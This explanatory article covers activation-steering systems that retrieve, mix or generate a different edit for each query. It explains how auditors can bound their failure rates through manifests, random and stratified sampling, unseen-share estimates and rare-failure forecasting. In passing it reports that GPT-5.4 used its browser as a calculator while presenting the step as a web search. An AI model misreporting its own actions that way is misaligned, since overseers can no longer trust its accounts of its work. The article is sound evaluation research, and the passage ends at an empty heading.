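# Auditing AI systems that compose a different activation edit for every query

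## How a model retrieves and applies activation edits

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering the numbers it computes while answering. The model's weights, the parameters set during training, stay the same. Researchers have used the technique to make models more truthful, more formal, less toxic, or more or less likely to refuse a request. Usually, an engineer prepares one alteration, tests it, and applies it to every query.

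Some newer systems hold a library of activation edits and look up, mix or generate one for each query as it arrives. An auditor, who has to test the system and say what others may rely on, can test the model and every entry in the library, but most answers will still come from a combination that nobody has tried. How much this matters depends on what the system stores and how it turns the stored material into the numbers it adds to the model's activations.

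### Activations, layers and steering vectors

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vector then passes through a series of layers. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, uses vectors of 2,560 numbers and has a few dozen layers. Each layer computes an update from the token's vector and the vectors of earlier tokens, then adds that update to the token's vector. Engineers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's running total into probabilities for the next token, picks one, appends it to the text and starts again.

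Activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes a query. Unlike the weights, they differ from query to query and from token to token. Most of the methods below edit the residual stream at one or a few layers. Others edit activations at individual attention heads, which are parallel units inside a layer. Each head gathers information from earlier tokens and adds a small vector to the residual stream.

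An activation edit is any change that software makes to these numbers while the model answers, and the commonest kind is a steering vector. To make one, an engineer collects two sets of texts that differ in some trait, for instance truthful and false answers to the same questions. She runs the model on both sets and records the activations at one layer, usually at the last token. The steering vector is the difference between the two averages:

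v = mean(activations on truthful answers) − mean(activations on false answers)

Suppose an activation had only two numbers. Two truthful answers give (3, 1) and (5, 3), which average to (4, 2). Two false ones give (1, 2) and (1, 0), which average to (1, 1). Subtracting the false average from the truthful one gives the steering vector, (3, 1), which points from the false answers toward the truthful ones. The subtraction mostly cancels whatever the two sets have in common, such as their topics.

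To apply the vector, the software waits until the model reaches the chosen layer on a new query and adds the vector to the activation h that it finds there:

h′ = h + αv

The number α is the strength of the edit. At α = 0.5, an activation of (2, 2) becomes (3.5, 2.5), and the remaining layers use the edited value. A very small α has no visible effect, and a large one ruins the text. In *IDEEA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) saw output turn into gibberish soon after they raised the strength of one kind of vector beyond 3.

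Using one vector at one strength is easy to describe and test, but it works unevenly. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) cites several groups who found steering fragile and very sensitive to strength, and who often got poor results from a single strength across varied inputs. Using a single direction can cause the same problem, since the vector that corrects a false answer about history may not correct one about medicine. Per-query systems are meant to avoid these problems by composing a different edit for each query.

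### One query through a library of 1,000 edits

A hypothetical assistant answers questions about health. Its operator has made 1,000 steering vectors, each from its own pair of text sets, and stored them in an edit library. The library stores each vector with a key, a numerical description of the kind of query the vector is meant for. When a query comes in, a component called the retriever finds the four vectors whose keys are closest to it. The system averages these vectors and adds the result to the residual stream at layer 20.

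A user writes: "My mother takes warfarin. Can she have ibuprofen for her back?" The retriever first passes the question through an embedding model, a small network that places texts of similar meaning close together, and gets a vector for the whole question. It compares this vector with each of the 1,000 keys by cosine similarity, a measure that equals 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The top of the ranking looks like this:

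| Rank | Edit | Similarity to the query |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Warn about drug interactions | 0.82 |
| 2 | Refer the user to a pharmacist or doctor | 0.79 |
| 3 | Use plain words | 0.74 |
| 4 | Answer first, explain afterwards | 0.71 |
| 5 | Reassure a worried relative | 0.70 |

The system takes the first four and computes

v̄ = (v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄) / 4, then h′ = h + αv̄

at layer 20, for every token of the answer. This particular edit (these four vectors at a quarter each, at this strength, in this layer) is the composition for this query. The operator may have tested all four vectors one at a time without ever having run this average.

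The fifth edit fell 0.01 short of being selected. If the user had written "my mother is worried", the edit for reassurance might well have replaced the one for answering first, and the model would have received a different combined edit for what is medically the same question.

Because the composition rule here is a plain average, the size of the edit depends on how closely the retrieved vectors align. Suppose that every stored vector has length 1. If the four retrieved vectors point in the same direction, their average also has length 1. If they are all at right angles to one another, the average has length 0.5, and the same α produces an edit half as large. Two opposed vectors cancel. An engineer can rescale the average to a set length to even out the sizes of the edits, but this also scales up to full size the small remainder left when vectors nearly cancel.

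The imaginary assistant always applies an edit, even when a query resembles nothing in its library. Many real designs include a gate, a rule that leaves the model's activations unedited unless some similarity passes a threshold. Published designs also differ from the example at nearly every other step.

### Picking one direction from a small set

The smallest change from using a fixed vector is to keep several directions for one trait and pick among them. Wang and colleagues do this in IDEEA, mainly for truthfulness. They suspect that a confident correct statement, a careful hedge and a refusal, which can all count as truthful, are represented separately in a model's activations. A single vector pushes every input the same way, and in a model trained for chat this tends to produce "I have no comment", which is never false but isn't useful.

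IDEEA works on attention heads, and only on those whose activations best separate truthful answers from untruthful ones. At each such head it sorts the recorded truthful activations into a few clusters, between two and six, and sorts the untruthful ones into the same number. It then pairs every untruthful cluster with one truthful cluster, choosing the pairing in which the arrows between partners agree most in direction. (With six clusters on each side there are 720 possible pairings, few enough to try them all.) These arrows are the head's library. As the model answers, the software looks at the head's current activation a, picks one arrow v*, and adds it:

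a′ = a + ασv*

Here σ is the standard deviation of the activations at that head, so a head whose activations vary more gets a bigger push. One version of the method picks the arrow best aligned with a, which is meant to disturb the existing content least. Another finds the cluster centre nearest to a and uses that cluster's arrow.

Wang and colleagues tested both on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and scored each model by multiplying its rate of truthful answers by its rate of informative ones. Across six models, the alignment version improved on the unsteered score by 34.2% on average, and the best fixed method, Spectral Editing of Activations, by 17.4%. Nearly all of that gap comes from Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model, whose score rose from 0.279 to 0.572 under IDEEA and fell slightly under the fixed method. Across the other five models, the average gain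 was about 20% for IDEEA and 21% for Spectral Editing. Llama 2 7B refused 31% of the questions when steered with a single mean-difference vector at each head, and 8% with either IDEEA or Spectral Editing.

A looser variant, which let each input combine any truthful cluster with any untruthful one, scored lower than the nearest-centre version on all six models.

An auditor could review six arrows per head quickly, but each edited head selects its own arrow, so there are far more combinations than arrows. Llama 2 7B has 32 heads in a layer, and Wang and colleagues always edited at least that many heads. Even with only two arrows per head, 32 heads allow 2³², or more than four billion, combinations. The selections also interact, because an edit in an early layer changes the activations that later heads use to select their arrows. Wang and colleagues list this drift among the method's limitations.

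*Query-Routed Activation Editing with Truth-hierarchical Preference Optimization* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, March 2026) presents QRAE, a method that also uses the query to choose which heads to edit, then adjusts the vector to the query. QRAE beat earlier methods by up to 13.2% on a multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA, and the benefit carried over to two other question sets.

*TASK Memory* (Zhao, Pu and colleagues, November 2026) describes a design that chooses between just two vectors. It is for assistants that write down facts as they learn them and later put the relevant note into the prompt. Models misuse such notes in two opposite ways. They either ignore the note and repeat a stale fact from their weights, or apply it to the wrong person or thing. Each note therefore comes with one vector that pushes the model to adopt it and another that pushes the model to keep its own answer. Each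 note also comes with a small, removable change to the weights, whose key serves as the note's address. A gate measures how strongly the query matches that address. If the match reaches the threshold, the system shows the note and adds the first vector. Otherwise, it withholds the note and adds the second. The model is therefore edited even when the gate is closed, though an auditor might easily assume otherwise.

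The results give a good reason for choosing an edit for each query. On Qwen3-8B, the rate at which the model attributed a note to the wrong subject fell from 39.2% to 7.5%. Fixed steering toward the notes, without a gate, scored 0.780, worse than the 0.811 for no steering, on a measure that combines using notes when they apply and ignoring them when they don't. Zhao and colleagues leave facts in the text and store none in the vectors, whereas RILKE and the gated store in *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (2026) keep remembered content in the activation edits.

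### Averaging and pooling what the retriever returns

The published design nearest to the imaginary health assistant also averages retrieved vectors, but it repeats the exercise every few words. Do, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Steering With Episodic Memory For Large Language Models*, call it DSEM. Its memory consists of demonstrations. For the task of cleaning up toxic language, a demonstration is a toxic sentence x and a neutral rewriting y, and the system stores the difference between their activations across all layers:

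v_demo = h(y) − h(x)

It also stores the rewriting in growing pieces: the first four tokens, the first eight, and so on.

When a new sentence arrives, the retriever ranks the stored sentences twice, once by similarity of meaning and once by shared words. It merges the two rankings by giving each stored sentence the score 1/(60 + rank by meaning) + 1/(60 + rank by words), and keeps the best few, often nine in the experiments. Once the model has written its first four tokens, the retriever compares the text so far with the stored pieces of those few demonstrations, picks the closest pieces, and averages their vectors into v_memory. The system then mixes this average with a global vector that it computed once from all the demonstrations:

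v_steer = (1 − δ) · v_memory + δ · v_global

The system adds the mixture at every layer while the model generates the next four tokens, then repeats the retrieval. A forty-token answer can therefore involve ten different edits.

Do and colleagues intend δ as a measure of how uncertain the retrieval is. If d stands for the distances from the query to the retrieved sentences, then

δ = (mean d − min d) / (max d − min d)

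except that δ is 0 when the very same sentence is already in the memory. The formula has an odd property. Take four retrieved sentences at distances 0.10, 0.12, 0.14 and 0.20. The mean is 0.14, so δ is 0.4. Now add 0.6 to every distance, so that nothing in the memory resembles the query. The result is still 0.4. The weight responds to the pattern of the distances and not to their size, and a query from far outside the memory can receive as large a share of retrieved vectors as a query from the middle of it.

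The paper's account of how an answer begins is also inconsistent. According to the prose, the system uses the vectors of the nearest sentences before it generates the first token, because there is no text yet to compare, and switches to the nearest pieces afterwards. The printed equation and the pseudocode reverse these two cases. Do and colleagues almost certainly meant the version in the prose. Still, two engineers could follow the paper and build systems that compose different edits for the same query, and an auditor would have to read the running code to find out which one she had.

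Llama-2-7B-chat was given 700 toxic sentences to rewrite. Its output was toxic for 39.00% of them without steering, 17.86% with the best fixed vector, and 15.70% with DSEM and 100 demonstrations, so retrieval lowered the rate by about two points beyond the best fixed vector. Retrieval helped much more when the task was to make informal sentences formal. On one dataset, 85.00% of the outputs with DSEM passed as formal, compared with 69.36% for the best fixed vector. In a smaller test on the same dataset, with ten demonstrations, 50.28% passed with the global vector alone, 63.79% with the retrieved vectors alone, and 66.04% with the mixture.

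Do and colleagues also tried a memory of 1,000 demonstrations, the size of the health assistant's library, on Gemma 2 9B. Toxicity fell from 4.29% to 4.00%, but the outputs were slightly less similar to the reference sentences. The researchers concluded that larger memories introduce noise.

Averaging leaves the stored vectors recognisable, but *Neural Procedural Memory* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) derives a new vector for each task. Its models act as agents in four simulated settings: a household, an online shop, a school science laboratory and a grid world. The system builds its memory from sixteen earlier attempts at each training task. When some attempts succeeded and others failed, it stores the activations from successes and failures as contrasting pairs. When the agent mostly failed, the system splits each failed attempt into steps that made progress and steps that repeated a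 command or drew an error message, and stores those two groups as a pair.

For a new task the procedure runs as follows:

- The retriever finds the eight most similar past tasks.
- The system chooses which kind of contrast to use. If the successful runs among those tasks were more than 1.5 times as long as the average for that setting, it contrasts good and bad steps. Otherwise it contrasts whole attempts.
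- It pools all the chosen pairs, centres them, and computes their first principal component, the direction along which the pooled activations vary most. This direction is the steering vector v(q) for the task q.
- It tries several strengths and keeps the largest one at which the model's next-token probabilities stay within a set distance of the unsteered ones.
- It adds αv(q) at every step of generation, in layers 17 to 19 of the Qwen3 models.

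This library contains only the raw material for edits, so an auditor would find no finished edits in it to test. A principal component also defines a line but not which direction along it to push, so any implementation needs a rule for choosing the sign. That rule determines whether the vector encourages the successful behaviour or the failed one.

On Qwen3-8B, the average score over the four settings was 30.63 without memory and 36.32 with Neural Procedural Memory. One fixed vector raised the score only to 31.89, and the other lowered it to 22.79. These results strongly support tailoring the vector to the task, but the support for using a vector in place of words is weaker, because written workflows (step-by-step instructions drawn from past successes and placed in the prompt) scored 37.90. Combining written workflows with Neural Procedural Memory gave the best score, 41.89.

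Steering leaves the prompt free for other text, but it does not start the agent any sooner. Zhao and colleagues report that finding the tasks, deriving the vector, choosing the strength and reading the prompt take about 293 milliseconds in total, compared with about 294 milliseconds for retrieving and reading a written memory.

As the researchers enlarged the pool of past experience, the parts of the vector tied to general habits, such as exploring, kept growing, but the parts tied to a specific task, such as putting an object in the right place, peaked at a moderate pool size and then declined. The choice to retrieve the eight most similar tasks therefore affects every edit the system composes.

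### Trained routers and generated vectors

All these designs use a similarity score or some other geometric rule to choose the edit for each query. *RISER* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a small trained network, called a router. Its library contains only six vectors. To build it, the researchers paired each of 500 exam questions with one prompt that encourages careful reasoning and one that suppresses it, computed difference vectors, and sorted these into six clusters. They then averaged each cluster and scaled the result to length 1. The six entries are labelled numerical calculation, logical reasoning, ethical alignment, reading comprehension, scientific analysis and domain knowledge. They are close to perpendicular, so they overlap little.

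The router reads the activation h of the query's last token at one layer, layer 20 in Qwen2.5-7B. For each library vector vᵢ it outputs a switch wᵢ, which is 0 or 1, and a strength αᵢ between 0 and 2. The switch is on when the router's confidence passes 0.7. The edit is the weighted sum:

h′ = h + Σ wᵢαᵢvᵢ

The six vectors can be switched on or off in only 64 combinations, and an auditor could test every one. But the strengths vary continuously, so each combination with at least one vector on includes infinitely many edits. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the router assigned average strengths of 1.24 to scientific analysis, between 0.65 and 0.72 to three other vectors, 0.35 to numerical calculation and 0.11 to ethical alignment.

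Ye and colleagues trained the router in two stages. First, they searched for settings that produced correct answers on 200 examples and trained the router to reproduce those settings. Then they used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and a penalty for moving the model's word probabilities far from their unsteered values. The reward doesn't address harmful requests, so benchmark gains don't show what edits the router composes for them.

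Those gains ranged from 3.4 to 6.5 percentage points over the plain Qwen2.5-7B on seven benchmarks. On the MATH benchmark, RISER matched a LoRA adapter, a small trained add-on to the weights, at 53.3%, with answers about a third as long. Letting the router mix vectors helped only on some tasks. When the router could use only its single strongest vector, RISER's score fell from 53.3% to 51.6% on MATH and from 36.8% to 33.5% on GPQA, but rose from 59.8% to 60.2% on TruthfulQA. A fixed vector also beat RISER on a benchmark of ethical judgement, 53.2% to 52.1%. Composition seems to help when a question calls for several skills at once, and to be unnecessary or slightly harmful when one edit suits every question.

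Ye and colleagues extended the library with a seventh vector, for writing code, and briefly retrained the router on 200 examples. The model's success rate on a set of programming problems rose from 56.3% to 59.9%, compared with 57.2% for a fixed vector, and they saw no significant change on the earlier benchmarks. Moving a finished router and library to a model from another family brought no benefit, so any evaluation of such a system applies to only one base model.

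Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025), in *HYPERSTEER*, do away with the library. An operator writes an instruction in ordinary words, for example to answer in the syntax of the programming language C. A second network reads the instruction s and the user's query x, and produces a vector on the spot:

H(s, x) = Δ, then h′ = h + Δ

This second network, a hypernetwork, starts as a copy of the model it will steer, with some of the later layers removed. In the best version, it also takes the steered model's activations on the query as input. Sun and colleagues trained it on about 16,000 instructions to make the steered model write the answer each instruction called for.

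A judge model graded each answer from 0 to 2 on following the query, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so a low grade on any one reduces it sharply. On Gemma 2 9B, with instructions the hypernetwork had never seen, HyperSteer scored 0.934, while writing the instruction into the prompt scored 1.091. The best earlier steering method scored 0.630, even though it had trained a vector for each test instruction, and the plain mean-difference vector scored 0.322. On instructions from its training set, HyperSteer roughly matched prompting, scoring 1.091 to prompting's 1.075.

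HyperSteer generates a vector from each pair of instruction and query, so there are as many possible vectors as pairs of texts, and an auditor has no stored entries to list or keys to check. Sun and colleagues also built a version that reads only the instruction. An operator who used it with a fixed list of permitted instructions could generate and store all the vectors in advance, which would give an auditor an ordinary library to go through item by item. However, that version scored only 0.633 on unseen instructions, compared with 0.934 for the full version. Work on generated edits has continued with UniSteer, a method cited in *DIAL* (2026) that also takes its directions from text. It uses flow matching, a technique for training a network to gradually transform one set of vectors into another.

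### Prototypes and public services

All of the systems above are research prototypes, and none is known to serve the public. Their developers tested them on benchmarks, and most of the systems ran on open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. Neural Procedural Memory has run only in simulated settings. Ye and colleagues write that any deployment of RISER would need further evaluation for safety and alignment.

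Ramp, a financial-software company, has built something close to a public service for the simpler technique. In its playground, Steer, users push Google's Gemma 3 27B toward a concept of their choice. According to ZenML's *Building an Interpretability Playground with Activation Steering* (2026), Ramp first tried a smaller model, found it unstable, and then ran experiments over 1,280 configurations to choose which layers to edit and how strongly. A retriever or router would instead pick the concept without showing the user.

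The engineering needed to go further is not very difficult. *AI Steerability 360* (2026) describes a free toolkit from IBM for building and comparing steering pipelines, and Ye and colleagues say that RISER's router takes about 10 megabytes of memory and fits into vLLM, a widely used program for running models at scale. So the lack of a known public system is weak evidence that none exists. An activation edit leaves no label on the text a user reads, and an operator who composed one for every query would not need to announce it.

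## What a sample of test queries shows about untested compositions

An auditor cannot try every composition, but she can test the whole system behind the health assistant's answers: the model, edit library, keys, retriever, gate, composition rule and strengths. If the operator freezes all these parts, the system becomes a fixed function of the query, so the same query always produces the same composition and therefore the same probabilities over possible answers.

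In the notation of *FineSteer* (2026), the edit is v = f(h), where h summarises the model's activations on the query. Steering with a single vector is the special case in which f ignores h. However intricate f is, an auditor can examine it like any other program, by feeding it queries and grading the answers. ("Query" here covers all the text that the model receives, including earlier turns of the conversation. In a system such as DSEM, which retrieves again every few tokens, the composition also depends on the words sampled so far, but the probabilities over whole answers still stay fixed.)

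### The manifest

The operator freezes the system by writing a manifest, a versioned list of everything that determines which edit a query receives. For a system like the health assistant it needs at least these entries, with a checksum for every file:

| Part | What the manifest fixes |
|---|---|
| Base model | Exact weights, number format, system prompt, chat template |
| Edit library | Every vector, plus the texts and the subtraction that produced it |
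| Keys | Every key, the embedding model, any rescaling of its output |
| Retriever | Similarity measure, number of edits returned, rule for ties, search index |
| Gate | Threshold for each edit and layer, and what happens below it |
| Composition rule | Weights, rescaling, rule for choosing a vector's sign |
| Application | Strength, layers, token positions, how often the system retrieves again |
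| Order of work | Whether the retriever reads activations before or after other edits act |
| Generation | Sampling temperature, length limit, other decoding settings |

The gated store in *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* makes its keys from the model's activations. It subtracts a mean activation and then rescales the result to suppress what all texts have in common. The mean and the rescaling both come from 100 generic prompts. So does each gate's threshold, which is the 95th percentile of those prompts' matches with the stored keys. Replacing the 100 prompts would therefore change which queries open the gate, even if every edit stayed the same.

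The store computes its keys and gates in a preliminary pass without edits, so an edit cannot open or close its own gate. IDEEA has no such pass, and its early edits affect later choices.

A description of how the edit vectors were made can't replace the vectors themselves. Wang and colleagues ran IDEEA's clustering from ten random starts at each head and kept the tightest result. Someone who rebuilt the library from the same texts with other random starts might get different vectors. Number format also matters, because coarser rounding can reverse the order of two edits whose similarities differ only in the third decimal place.

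### Possible, reachable and frequent compositions

With the system frozen, an auditor can count what it might do. Choosing four edits out of 1,000 gives

(1,000 × 999 × 998 × 997) / 24 = 41,417,124,750

possible sets. At one test a second, trying each set once would take about 1,313 years. A design like IDEEA with four arrows at each of 32 heads allows 4³², or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, combinations. Wang and colleagues got their best score on Mistral 7B with four arrows at 64 heads, which allows 3.4 × 10³⁸, and the heads choose afresh at every token.

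Most of these combinations will never occur. A composition is reachable only if some actual query would make the retriever produce it, and that depends on where the keys lie. One can picture each query as a point among the keys. All the points that share the same four nearest keys form a region, and each region corresponds to one retrievable set. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, note that mathematicians find the number of such regions notoriously hard to pin down. They prove instead that keys with too few numbers rule some sets out altogether. Suppose that every set of k items out of n is retrievable, with a gap of at least 2γ between the similarity of the weakest item chosen and that of the strongest item rejected. Then keys of d numbers must satisfy

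C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)ᵈ

where C(n, k) is the number of possible sets. For the health assistant with γ = 0.1, d has to be at least ln(41,417,124,750) / ln 11, which is 10.2, so 11 numbers. Embedding models use hundreds or thousands, and the theorem therefore excludes nothing here. It is also a loose bound. When Weller and colleagues optimised the keys and queries directly, retrieving every pair out of 100 items took more than 18 numbers, where the theorem demands only 4. What keeps most sets out of reach in the assistant is the subject matter. An edit about infant sleep and one about warfarin will seldom both make the top four, because for almost any question some other edit lies nearer.

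Even fewer compositions occur often. If the assistant answers a million queries a day and composes one edit for each, it can produce at most 365 million different compositions in a year, which is under 1% of the possible ones. Sampling test queries from real use automatically concentrates testing on the compositions that people get. It provides little evidence about compositions that only a strange or hostile query would produce, and finding those requires a deliberate worst-case search.

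### What 3,000 clean answers prove

Suppose the auditor draws 3,000 queries at random from the assistant's real traffic, runs them through the frozen system and finds none of the failures she is looking for, such as dangerous medical advice. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5% when p = 0.1%. Any higher rate would produce at least one failure in more than 95% of such samples, so she can state with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 0.1%. In general, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean tests.

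The result of this calculation does not depend on the number of possible compositions. It would be the same for a library of ten edits or ten million, because each query has its own composition, so a random sample of queries also samples compositions in proportion to their use.

| Clean test answers | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day this allows, at a million queries |
|---|---|---|
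| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

So a system can score perfectly on 3,000 test queries and still fail a thousand times a day. The 0.1% limit also assumes that the test queries are independent draws from the kind of traffic the system will face, that the manifest stays the same, and that the grader notices failures. A grader who misses half of them raises the limit to 0.2%.

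OpenAI has tried this approach on a large scale with ordinary models. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took random ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message and had a new model write the next answer. They say that coverage then depends largely on sample size and on whether the graders can spot problems. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the rates in real use. The median error across releases was a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

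Williams and colleagues' worst prediction was for how often GPT-5.4 used its browser as a calculator while presenting the step as a web search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. They traced most of their large errors to differences between the test set-up and the live service. With a perfect copy of the live service, their largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. An auditor who ran a well-drawn sample through a slightly different retriever would likewise be measuring a different system from the live one.

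Overall, simulation was no more accurate than assuming that each rate would stay where it had been for the previous model, though it did better on 8 of the 11 misbehaviours whose rates changed by half or more. Outside auditors usually have no access to private traffic. When Williams and colleagues used public conversations from the WildChat dataset, the average error grew from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. For an outside auditor of the health assistant, public chats may also trigger quite different edits than patients' questions do.

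### How much traffic falls on untested compositions

Random testing bounds the failure rate but doesn't show what share of future answers will come from compositions that have already been tested. The Good–Turing method, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, estimates that share from the test sample alone.

Let p_c be the share of queries that receive composition c. After n test queries, c is still untested with probability (1 − p_c)ⁿ, and the next query receives it with probability p_c. Adding this up over all compositions gives the expected share of traffic that falls on untested ones:

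U = Σ p_c (1 − p_c)ⁿ

Now take n + 1 queries and count the compositions that turn up exactly once. For c, the single appearance can fall in any of n + 1 places, and the other n queries all have to miss it. The expected count is therefore

E[seen once] = Σ (n + 1) p_c (1 − p_c)ⁿ = (n + 1) U

Dividing by n + 1 gives U. *Forking* (2026) uses the same identity to estimate how often a text will continue in a way that a model has not seen. With thousands of queries, the difference between n and n + 1 is negligible, so the estimate is the number of compositions seen once divided by the number of queries. Intuitively, if a given query in the sample had come last, its composition would have been new exactly when no other query shared it.

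Suppose the auditor logs 5,000 random queries to the health assistant and finds 4,100 sets of edits that occur exactly once. Then 4,100 / 5,000 = 82% of future queries should receive a set that is not in the log. If another 200 sets occur exactly twice, then by a similar argument 2 × 200 / 5,000 = 8% of future queries should receive a set that has been tested once. Together, 90% of answers would come from compositions tested at most once. In simulations on two artificial distributions of 100 items each, *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025) found that the estimated unseen share followed the true share closely and became steadier with more data.

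An 82% untested share may sound like a failed audit, but it is compatible with a good bound. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, split a system's accuracy into a part from well-supported cases and a part from the rest. The same split works for failures:

overall rate = 0.18 × (rate on tested sets) + 0.82 × (rate on untested sets)

If all 5,000 answers were clean, the overall failure rate is at most about 0.06%. Untested sets make up 82% of queries, so their failure rate can be no higher than 0.06% / 0.82, or about 0.07%. If they made up only 2% of queries, the same clean sample would allow a failure rate of 3% on those sets. The limit is therefore looser when untested sets make up a smaller share of queries.

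A single test is weak evidence about a composition, so Pal and colleagues also let the auditor set a minimum number of observations. They applied this to motion sensors and hospital records. With a minimum of five, about 95% of the cases in a set of 275 hospital admissions fell into diagnostic categories with too few observations. This generally happens when a small sample is spread over many categories.

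For designs with continuous weights, the estimate is useful only if the auditor groups similar compositions. With RISER's six vectors at strengths from 0 to 2, almost every query receives its own exact mixture. If every composition occurs only once, the estimated untested share is 100%, however many tests she runs. She could round each strength to the nearest 0.5 and count an unused vector as 0. This gives five levels for each of six vectors, or 5⁶ = 15,625 groups. Rounding to the nearest 0.25 gives 9⁶ = 531,441 groups.

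The estimated share of untested compositions depends on how they are grouped. Pal and colleagues point out that merging cases can only make coverage look better. Conversely, *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) treats its estimates as upper limits because its grouping separates some items that mean the same thing. An auditor should fix the grouping before seeing any results, report the untested share at more than one level of detail, and compare answers within groups to check that members behave alike. Groups probably need to be narrower at high edit strengths, where a small increase can turn fluent text into gibberish.

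### Rare edits and stratified sampling

The average failure rate can be acceptable even if one edit fails every time. Suppose the assistant retrieves an edit for a rare drug once in 10,000 queries. In 3,000 random tests, the auditor would encounter that edit 0.3 times on average, and she has a 74% chance of never encountering it. If the edit produced dangerous advice on every use, it would add only 0.01 percentage points to the overall failure rate, well within the 0.1% limit. At a million queries a day, everyone who asked about the drug, about a hundred people a day, would receive that advice.

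Stratified sampling deals with this by setting a quota for every edit. If an edit is used 300 times without a failure, the auditor can put an upper bound of about 1% on its failure rate. Testing 1,000 edits this way takes 300,000 uses, and since each query uses four edits, the auditor needs at least 75,000 queries. That minimum is enough only if every query uses four edits that are all still short of their quotas. Common edits such as "use plain words" will far exceed theirs, so the real number is between 75,000 and 300,000. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would multiply all these figures by ten.

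Finding the queries takes less compute than answering them. The auditor can run the retriever alone over a long log, record which edits it selects for each query, and choose the queries she needs before the model generates anything. To find 300 natural uses of the edit that appears once in 10,000 queries, she needs a log of about three million queries, or three days of traffic. If the log is too short, she can write suitable queries herself, but the 1% limit then applies only to the queries she wrote, not to the ones patients ask.

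The sample now contains far too many rare edits, so the auditor has to weight each answer down by how over-represented its kind of query is. The queries for the rare drug might make up 0.4% of her sample (300 out of 75,000) but only 0.01% of traffic. If 30 of the 300 fail, a raw count adds 0.04 percentage points to the overall failure rate, 40 times the 0.001 points they contribute in real use. She also has to correct the thousand separate limits, because each holds with 95% confidence and as many as 50 could be wrong. For all thousand to hold together at 95%, she has to raise the limit she draws from 300 clean uses from 1% to about 3.2%, or collect roughly 990 clean uses of each edit to keep it at 1%.

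Quotas for single edits also leave most pairs of edits untried, and covering those takes a test plan of its own.

### Forecasting failures too rare to sample

Some failures are too rare to detect with any sample of practical size. OpenAI states that its simulations could not be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A catastrophe that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest stratified sampling, which requires some idea of where to look. Other researchers have tried to forecast rare failures from the near misses in a small sample.

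A query that gets a safe answer today may get a harmful one on the thousandth try. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore measure each test query's probability p of a harmful answer, instead of recording only whether one answer was harmful. They find that −log₁₀ p for the worst queries tends to shrink by a constant factor with every tenfold increase in the number of queries. As an invented example, suppose the worst query in a hundred has p = 10⁻⁵ and the worst in a thousand has p = 10⁻³. Then −log₁₀ p has shrunk from 5 to 3, a factor of 0.6. Applying the same factor again gives 1.8 for the worst query in 10,000 (p = 1.6%) and 1.08 for the worst in 100,000 (p = 8.3%). These forecasts use only a thousand test queries, none with p above 0.1%.

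Jones and colleagues fit this trend to the ten highest values in the sample. They tested the method on Claude models with automatically written requests for dangerous chemical and biological instructions, mostly by measuring the probability of a specific harmful sentence. Their forecasts of the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000 queries, made from samples of 100 to 1,000, were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution.

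Estimating p by sampling the model directly takes many samples. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use activation steering to reduce the number needed. They steer a copy of the model toward harmful answers, sample from the copy, and weight each harmful answer by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the copy. The sum of these weights, divided by the number of samples, estimates how often the original would answer harmfully. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities near 1 in 10,000. They also showed that testing one answer per query can miss most of the requests that a model sometimes answers harmfully. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always picked the most likely next token, but to 74% of them at least once when it generated 10,000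 random answers to each.

Angell and colleagues used the estimates from 30% of a pool of 7,725 reworded requests to reliably predict the worst risk among the other 70%. This was probably easier than predicting the worst risk in real traffic, because the pool consisted of 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, so a random split puts rewordings of the same request on both sides.

For still rarer events, the estimate can depend on the method. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compares ways of estimating the probability of a particular next token when that probability is between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, using transformers of one, two and four layers. Methods that searched for triggering inputs often found none and returned zero. A method that recombined recorded activations tended to overestimate. The paper's new method was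 more accurate than the recombining method when errors in both directions counted equally, but the recombining method could score better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily. An auditor of medical advice would presumably accept some false alarms, and should not treat an estimate of zero as proof of safety.

None of these groups tested a system that composes edits, and a forecast can fail on such a system. The forecast by Jones and colleagues relies on a trend that must continue smoothly from ordinary queries to the worst ones. A single broken edit that the retriever selects once in 10,000 queries need not follow that trend, and a sample of 1,000 queries has only a 9.5% chance of including it. If the sample misses it, the ten highest values all come from queries that didn't use the edit, so the forecast doesn't account for it. A separate forecast for the queries that use each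 edit would help, but it would need the larger samples that stratification requires.

### New prompts and retrieved text

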